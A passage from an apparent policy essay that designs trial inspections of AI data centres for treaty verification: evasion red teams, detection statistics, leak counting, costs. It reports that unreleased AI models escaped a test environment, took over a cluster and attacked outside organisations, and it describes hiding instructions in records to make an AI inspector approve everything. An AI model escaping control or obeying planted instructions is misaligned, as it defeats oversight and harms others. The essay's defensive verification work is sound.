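These tests have covered only instruments. There appears to be no published mock inspection of a data centre, and no published role-play of two governments negotiating access to one. The closest recent event seems to be a two-day workshop in April 2026, described in AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University in Sweden. About 60 arms control specialists and students worked with data on past agreements but did not inspect anything.

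No one therefore knows how long a data centre's operators would keep inspectors waiting, which rooms they would close, or whether the inspectors would notice an unlisted server. In the weapons exercises, similar practical matters often caused as much trouble as the instruments did.

Staffing could be another problem. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to AMC Insights, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AMC Insights also noted that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, while the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work. An 18-month trial like Lucid's could easily end with good results for chips and training methods that developers have already replaced.

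## How to stage a trial inspection for an AI agreement

The closest published plan for a trial inspection of AI chips comes from IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP proposes a contest in which each team runs a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team broke one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed red-team exercises as future work, and testing against evasion was still an open question in the 2026 programme of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*.

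IFP's outline has no fixed access levels, no set number of honest trials and no count of leaked secrets. The 1967 bomb test had all three, and its results would be much less useful without them. The design below adds them to IFP's idea. Some parts come from other published proposals, which are named where they appear, and the rest is inference from earlier exercises. Nobody has tried the whole design.

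A host runs a data centre with 512 AI chips and declares each day how it is using them. An evasion team among the host's staff has sealed orders to break the agreement on some days, and everyone works honestly on the others. The inspectors do not know which days are which, and a control team keeps a record of what actually happened.

### The rule and the site

The organisers first need a rule for the simulated cheater to break. A good first choice is that the chips may run finished models but not train new ones. IFP, Lucid Computing and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* all give inference-only use as an example of something to check.

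The rule needs a more precise definition before anyone can score the exercise. In this design, a violation is any program that changes a model's weights and uses at least 5 per cent of the day's chip time, or about 614 chip-hours. Without a minimum, the evasion team could win by training something too small to matter.

Even this wording has a loophole. In reinforcement learning, the host could generate a model's practice answers on these chips, which counts as inference, then copy the answers to another building and change the weights there. Finding such gaps in a discussion takes much less effort than finding them after five months of testing.

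Cankaya argued in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that inspectors learn too little from the split between training and inference, and that the hardest violation to detect is secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. IFP mentions a rule that is even harder to verify, under which developers could use reinforcement learning only to make models safer, and says verifying it may be impossible in principle. Tests of both rules can wait for later trials, because inspectors who cannot catch ordinary training are unlikely to catch a forbidden use of an approved model.

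No trial can show that the rule is wise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors could confirm that a state kept within a limit on training without anyone knowing whether the limit made the world safer. The design also covers only declared sites, and finding a secret data centre is mostly a job for intelligence agencies.

IFP suggests clusters that draw less than one megawatt, and 512 chips should fit within that. The chips should not be ones that a company needs for its business. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends government red-team exercises against AI companies. It recommends aiming attacks on machine learning systems at separate test clusters, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. A test cluster is less realistic, but the organisers can partly make up for this by running a realistic mix of jobs on it,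 such as a chatbot with invented customers, a coding assistant and some scientific computing.

### Three access levels

The main thing to vary is how much the inspectors can see.

| Access level | What the inspectors get |
|---|---|
| 1. Remote | The host's list of chips, its daily log of jobs, and live video tours that the inspectors direct |
| 2. On site | Also visits to the computer halls, checks of serial numbers, and the inspectors' own power meters |
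| 3. Network | Also hashes of the data entering and leaving, and re-runs of randomly chosen jobs on chips the inspectors trust |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates visits as more invasive than video tours, which supports the order of the first two levels. Nobody has measured whether the third level would reveal more secrets than the second, and a company might well prefer installing a box that emits hashes over letting an outsider walk past its servers.

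Visits are less useful here than at a weapons site because workloads change in seconds. If an inspector needs ten minutes to get from the gate to the computer hall, the host can stop a hidden job and start an innocent one in that time, though it couldn't empty a bomb store. Visits can still show whether the declared chips are present and whether anyone has rerouted a cable around a meter. But evidence about what the chips were doing has to come from continuous records, and the host must hand over the hashes before it learns which records the inspectors will check.

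*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments could inspect data centres now, but that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day, so software would have to do most of the checking.

Digital evidence makes the trial easier to run. Three groups of inspectors can examine the same day's records at three access levels without getting in each other's way. The organisers can also save the records and give them to new inspectors a year later, which ACDA could not do with a dismantled bomb.

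The evasion team would cheat differently against each access level, so each sealed order has to name the level the team must beat. A day without cheating can count for all three levels.

### The evasion team

The evasion team should know exactly how the inspectors work, and should have a copy of their equipment and three months to practise on it. Cankaya notes that a state could prepare this way, secretly rehearsing attacks on a replica and using only the ones that worked reliably. A few extra days in which the evasion team knows only what is public would show how much the inspectors gain from secrecy.

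IFP would give each team full access to its cluster and a development budget. The evasion team's budget should be at least as large as the inspectors', and the organisers should publish both. Otherwise, a high detection rate might only reflect an underfunded evasion team.

The evaders also need to be independent of whoever built the equipment. Lucid's planned test meets this condition because the research institute hosting it will control the attacks. For a later pilot data centre, IFP wants the intelligence agencies' hackers to take part. IFP also warns that no mock competition will match what a leading state could do.

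But even a restricted team can find a lot. *AI Integrity* describes Eligible Receiver, a classified American exercise in 1997 in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team used only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and its findings helped bring about what became US Cyber Command.

Some methods, such as blackmailing an employee or altering the chips at the factory, have to be off limits to the red team. IFP suggests that experts look on paper for the weaknesses these methods would exploit, since a live exercise probably would not reveal them. The control team should list the excluded methods next to the detection rate, because the rate does not cover them.

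### One day of the trial

Each trial lasts a day and goes like this:

1. The control team gives the evasion team's leader a sealed order. A random draw settled all the orders before the exercise began.
2. The host declares the jobs it plans to run. It can amend the declaration during the day, as a real operator would need to.
3. If the order is to cheat, the evasion team runs its hidden job. On honest days it keeps the same hours and uses the same rooms, so that its movements reveal nothing.
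4. The control team records every program on the chips. The evasion team also writes a sealed account of what it did, in case its hidden job escaped the control team's recorder too.
5. The inspectors study the evidence, question the host and, at the two higher levels, visit if they wish.
6. By noon the next day, each inspection team says whether there was a violation, gives its evidence and states how confident it is. Nobody tells the inspectors whether they were right until the whole exercise is over.

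Unlike in 1967, the escorts should not know the day's order, and neither should most of the host's staff.

Chips fail, jobs crash and restart, and clerks enter the wrong model name even when nobody is cheating. When a check fails, Cankaya notes, the data doesn't show whether a cheat, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray caused it. The control team should therefore cause ordinary faults on perhaps a third of the honest days. On some of the cheating days, the evasion team will almost certainly blame a fault for something it did on purpose.

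Cankaya wants governments to test for typical false alarms before they deploy a system, and to agree on a procedure in which the host reveals more and more until both sides can tell error from malice. The trial can measure how often this procedure reaches the right answer, how long it takes and how much the host has to reveal.

Inspectors also need a reason not to accuse too freely. Suppose a correct accusation earns a team one point and a false one loses it three. An accusation then raises the team's expected score only if the team is more than 75 per cent sure, because at 75 per cent the expected gain (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3). A larger penalty would represent a more serious diplomatic risk.

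### Counting the secrets that leak

Companies will object that a trial inspection could expose their trade secrets and their customers' data, but using a test cluster removes most of that risk. The control team can fill it with openly available models and, say, 50 invented secrets, including a training recipe, a customer list and a network plan. Britain and Norway similarly used cobalt in place of plutonium.

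Invented secrets are also easier to count. Independent specialists would follow the inspectors and record every secret in view, as they did in 1967. A few inspectors should have separate orders to learn as much as they can, as the American visitors to Burghfield did in 2002. After the exercise, the specialists can check these inspectors' notes against the list of 50.

This partly answers Friedman's criticism, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that verification can never be "trustless", in part because each side must trust the other not to use inspections to collect intelligence. A trial can show how much intelligence a spy would get from an inspection, though not whether a rival government would spy.

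The specialists should record the size of each secret as well as its value. Suppose a faulty network monitor leaks one kilobyte a second. A 100-gigabyte model would take more than three years to leak, but a 30-kilobyte training recipe would take half a minute. A company might accept the monitor to protect its models but still refuse to use the cluster for any work that would reveal its recipes.

A trial inspection that uses invented secrets cannot reveal a leak that nobody thought of. Inspectors found such a leak in 1967, when they worked out the dimensions of secret components from unclassified containers. A company should therefore repeat the inspection in its real data centre, with its own staff as the inspectors, before it admits outsiders.

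### How many trials

If inspectors detect a share p of violations, and the trials are independent, their chance of catching all of n violations is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The organisers want to be 95 per cent confident that the detection rate is at least 90 per cent. They therefore need enough violations that a team with a rate of only 90 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

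0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

That means 29 planted violations with no misses. Showing a false alarm rate below 5 per cent takes 59 honest trials with no false alarms, because the same formula with 0.95 in place of 0.9 gives 58.4.

A single failure makes a large difference: if the inspectors catch 28 of 29, the result supports a detection rate of only about 85 per cent. One false alarm in 59 honest trials supports a false alarm rate below about 8 per cent. The organisers need more trials if they want to allow for failures and still support the original claims.

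| Failures allowed | Planted violations for a detection rate of at least 90% | Honest trials for a false alarm rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they planned for 29 violations but carried on to 46 after one miss, a team that detects 90 per cent of violations would pass about 7 per cent of the time instead of 5.

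Even a team that detects 95 per cent of violations has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29, so failing the test does not prove that the inspectors are bad. Organisers who expect a few misses should choose a longer test.

A lower target might be enough in an early trial. Cankaya argues that a state will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds what it expects to gain. If the state would lose twice as much by getting caught as it expects to gain, a detection rate just above 50 per cent would deter it. A trial in which inspectors found all five planted violations would support a rate of at least 50 per cent.

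These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, so the evaders should use many different disguises. The detection rate then applies to that mix as a whole. If negotiators want to know that inspectors can catch at least 90 per cent of each of five kinds of violation, they need 29 trials of each kind, or 145 at every access level. Several inspection teams should work at each level, because a single team's perfect record might reflect unusual skill.

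The basic test at three access levels needs 59 honest days and three sets of 29 days with a planted violation, a total of 146 days, or about five months. The host would be cheating on 60 per cent of those days, far more than under any likely treaty, so the inspectors would look harder than usual. Afterwards, the control team could keep the inspectors on routine duty for several months and plant a few violations without warning.

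The false alarm target of 5 per cent is also only a start, because a host that faced a verdict every day would receive about 18 false accusations a year. Supporting a rate below 1 per cent takes 299 honest trials without a false alarm. These trials take few resources, because cooperative data centres could supply records without an evasion team.

### Whether it would cost too much

The 1967 test took 43 person-years. At $500,000 a year, the low end of AMC Insights' pay range for senior AI engineers, the same effort would now cost about $21.5 million. Renting 512 chips for 146 days would cost $5.4 million if the organisers could get them for $3 an hour each. Buying the hardware would cost more. IFP estimates that a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an ideal cluster for prototypes can cost tens of millions.

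That is a lot for such a small field. In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical work to verify international AI agreements. Milton runs Amodo, which would benefit from more spending, but that gives him no obvious reason to understate the total.

A cost of about $27 million is not much compared with what the trial might save. Cankaya thinks verification equipment should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a data centre with $3 billion worth of chips, 1 per cent is $30 million, so the trial would pay for itself if it stopped governments from installing useless equipment in just one such building.

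Staff are harder to find than money. Milton counted about 15 full-time engineers in the field, and 43 person-years of work would occupy all of them for nearly three years. The organisers would have to recruit from cybersecurity firms, data centre operators and existing inspectorates, which would also give them evaders who had no part in designing the equipment.

### AI agents on both sides

A state that broke an AI agreement would probably use AI to help hide it, so the evasion team needs AI agents as well as people. According to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July 2026 to break out of a closed test environment and take over one of the company's computing clusters. They then attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. IFP also estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months.

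AI agents would be especially useful for rehearsing evasion. If any one disguise has a 1 per cent chance of beating the inspectors' equipment, an agent that tried 300 different disguises on a replica would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. Human evaders might try a few dozen in the time available, so without agents the exercise could seriously overstate the detection rate.

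Inspectors can use agents too. IFP proposes an AI inspector that reads the host's confidential records, reports only whether the host kept the agreement and then loses its memory of everything else. It could read far more than people could, and the host might prefer it to a human who would remember the records. But the host would supply those records and could hide instructions in them to make the AI inspector approve everything. IFP expects a "constant cat-and-mouse game" over such tricks. The evasion team should therefore attack the AI inspector on some of the planted days.

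Because the organisers can copy the evidence, they can run the same inspection days with people alone, with AI agents alone and with people working with agents. This would show quite directly how much the agents add, although nobody can replay the questioning of a host. The evaders should also be able to practise against the exact model the inspectors use, because under a treaty the host would have to approve that model and would therefore know which one to prepare for.

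Agents told to hide computing work and deceive people are dangerous, as the July incident suggests. The organisers should keep the cluster off the internet, give the control team a physical switch that cuts the power, and keep the ground truth on a machine the cluster cannot reach. The hidden jobs should train only small, harmless models, which the control team should delete afterwards.

### Publishing without teaching cheats

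Such an exercise would produce a tested list of ways to cheat. The list could help a government that planned to break an agreement, so it is reasonable to worry about publishing it. But secrecy would hinder weak cheaters far more than capable states, which can build their own replica and make their own list. It would also keep inspectors from fixing weaknesses they haven't heard about.

The control team can publish the results without revealing how the successful tricks worked. For each access level, it should immediately release the numbers of planted violations, violations caught, days without violations, false alarms, and secrets exposed. It should first send the details of each successful trick to the people who can fix the equipment. Those details could become public once the equipment is fixed, or after a year if it hasn't been.

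Everyone should sign these terms before the first trial, as Lucid and its partner plan to do, because the results will embarrass somebody. Too much secrecy is also harmful. ACDA classified its results from the missile plants in 1966, so no later negotiator outside the government could learn from them.

The scores also need an expiry date. AMC Insights thinks AI inspection procedures would need continuous revision, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some checks suit only current methods of training language models. If cyber capabilities kept doubling every five months, they would grow about twelvefold in 18 months, and an evasion team would look weak by the end of that period. The organisers should therefore publish the types of chip, training methods and AI agents they used. They should stage 29 new planted violations every year, or sooner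 if the chips, methods or agents change greatly.

### From a tabletop to rival states

The full design is too expensive and too complicated to try first. A sequence of smaller trials would catch the cheap mistakes early.

| Step | What happens | What the organisers must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Experts debate the rule and attack the design on paper | Referees agree on which jobs break the rule, and no cheap trick defeats the design |
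| One rack | An evasion team attacks equipment on a few servers | The builders have fixed every serious fault, the evaders have attacked the repairs, and a month of honest work has set off no unexplained alarms |
| One site | The full 146-day trial | At least one access level passes both tests and leaks no more than the host can accept |
| Allied states | Foreign inspectors visit several sites, then the countries swap roles | The scores hold up with foreign inspectors, and the two sides can settle disputes in time |
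| Rival states | Each side inspects a test site run by the other | Before relying on the system in a treaty, both governments accept the equipment after attacking it privately |

For the tabletop exercise, three referees could separately sort 50 sample jobs into permitted and forbidden. If they disagree about more than one or two, the rule needs rewriting. IFP proposes that judges screen proposed systems in a similar way before anyone receives hardware.

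Amodo and Lucid are already working on the rack stage. Success there would be evidence about the equipment but not about inspecting a whole building. Lucid says nobody has solved how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure each is correctly installed.

For the single site, Milton suggests data centres in Britain's AI Growth Zones (areas the government has chosen for AI development) or national research computers such as Isambard. Milton bases the trial on the practice inspections that Britain held at its own military sites from 1988. These are a good precedent for protecting secrets but a poor one for detection, because the published accounts mention no planted violations. However, Milton also wants national security experts to attack the equipment.

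*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a cheat could split a large training run among several small data centres that each look innocent. A trial at one site cannot test for this, but three allied states could divide one hidden run among their sites and see whether inspectors who share their findings notice it. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification, and ten governments already belong to a network of such institutes. Milton hopes for international experiments in 2027.

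Rival states will not show each other their best evasion tricks, so a joint trial between them could not produce a trustworthy detection rate. Each would have to measure that rate at home first, much as ACDA advised another all-American test before any foreigners took part. Together they could find out whether each accepts the other's equipment, how they handle a false alarm and where the inspection stalls. Milton and Amodo both point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Each government saw the other's instruments at work, though neither was trying to cheat.

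The United States and China could discuss such a trial in their new AI dialogue, where IFP wants them to discuss which verification technologies they would accept. China may have few specialists to send. After a workshop of about 40 people in California, Cankaya wrote in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a community working on AI treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. IFP concedes that American government involvement could make other governments trust the equipment less, though it thinks speed matters more. Inviting Chinese engineers to the tabletop and rack stages would probably help with both problems.

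### Whether it is too early

It makes sense to rehearse inspections even before anyone has written a treaty. UNIDIR had no treaty for Menzingen, so it wrote its own protocol and held the inspection eleven months after a preparatory workshop in Geneva. Negotiators were still drafting the chemical weapons treaty when its trials took place, so they could use the results.

Waiting is also risky. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the more effective checks will take at least two years to develop. If a crisis suddenly made governments want an agreement, they would have to rely on whatever already worked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) drew a similar lesson from nuclear treaties and recommended building an initial, incomplete system for AI, with enough legal authority and precedent that governments could quickly close the gaps once they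 wanted to. Harack and colleagues argued that early work could also make an agreement easier to reach by lowering its cost and easing security worries.

The objection is right that the detection rates from an inference-only trial will not apply if negotiators eventually choose a different rule. This is a good reason to spend little on the first rule until the tabletop exercise and the rack test have shown that inspectors can check it at all. The methods for counting chips, escorting visitors, measuring leaks and settling false alarms would still be useful under a different rule.
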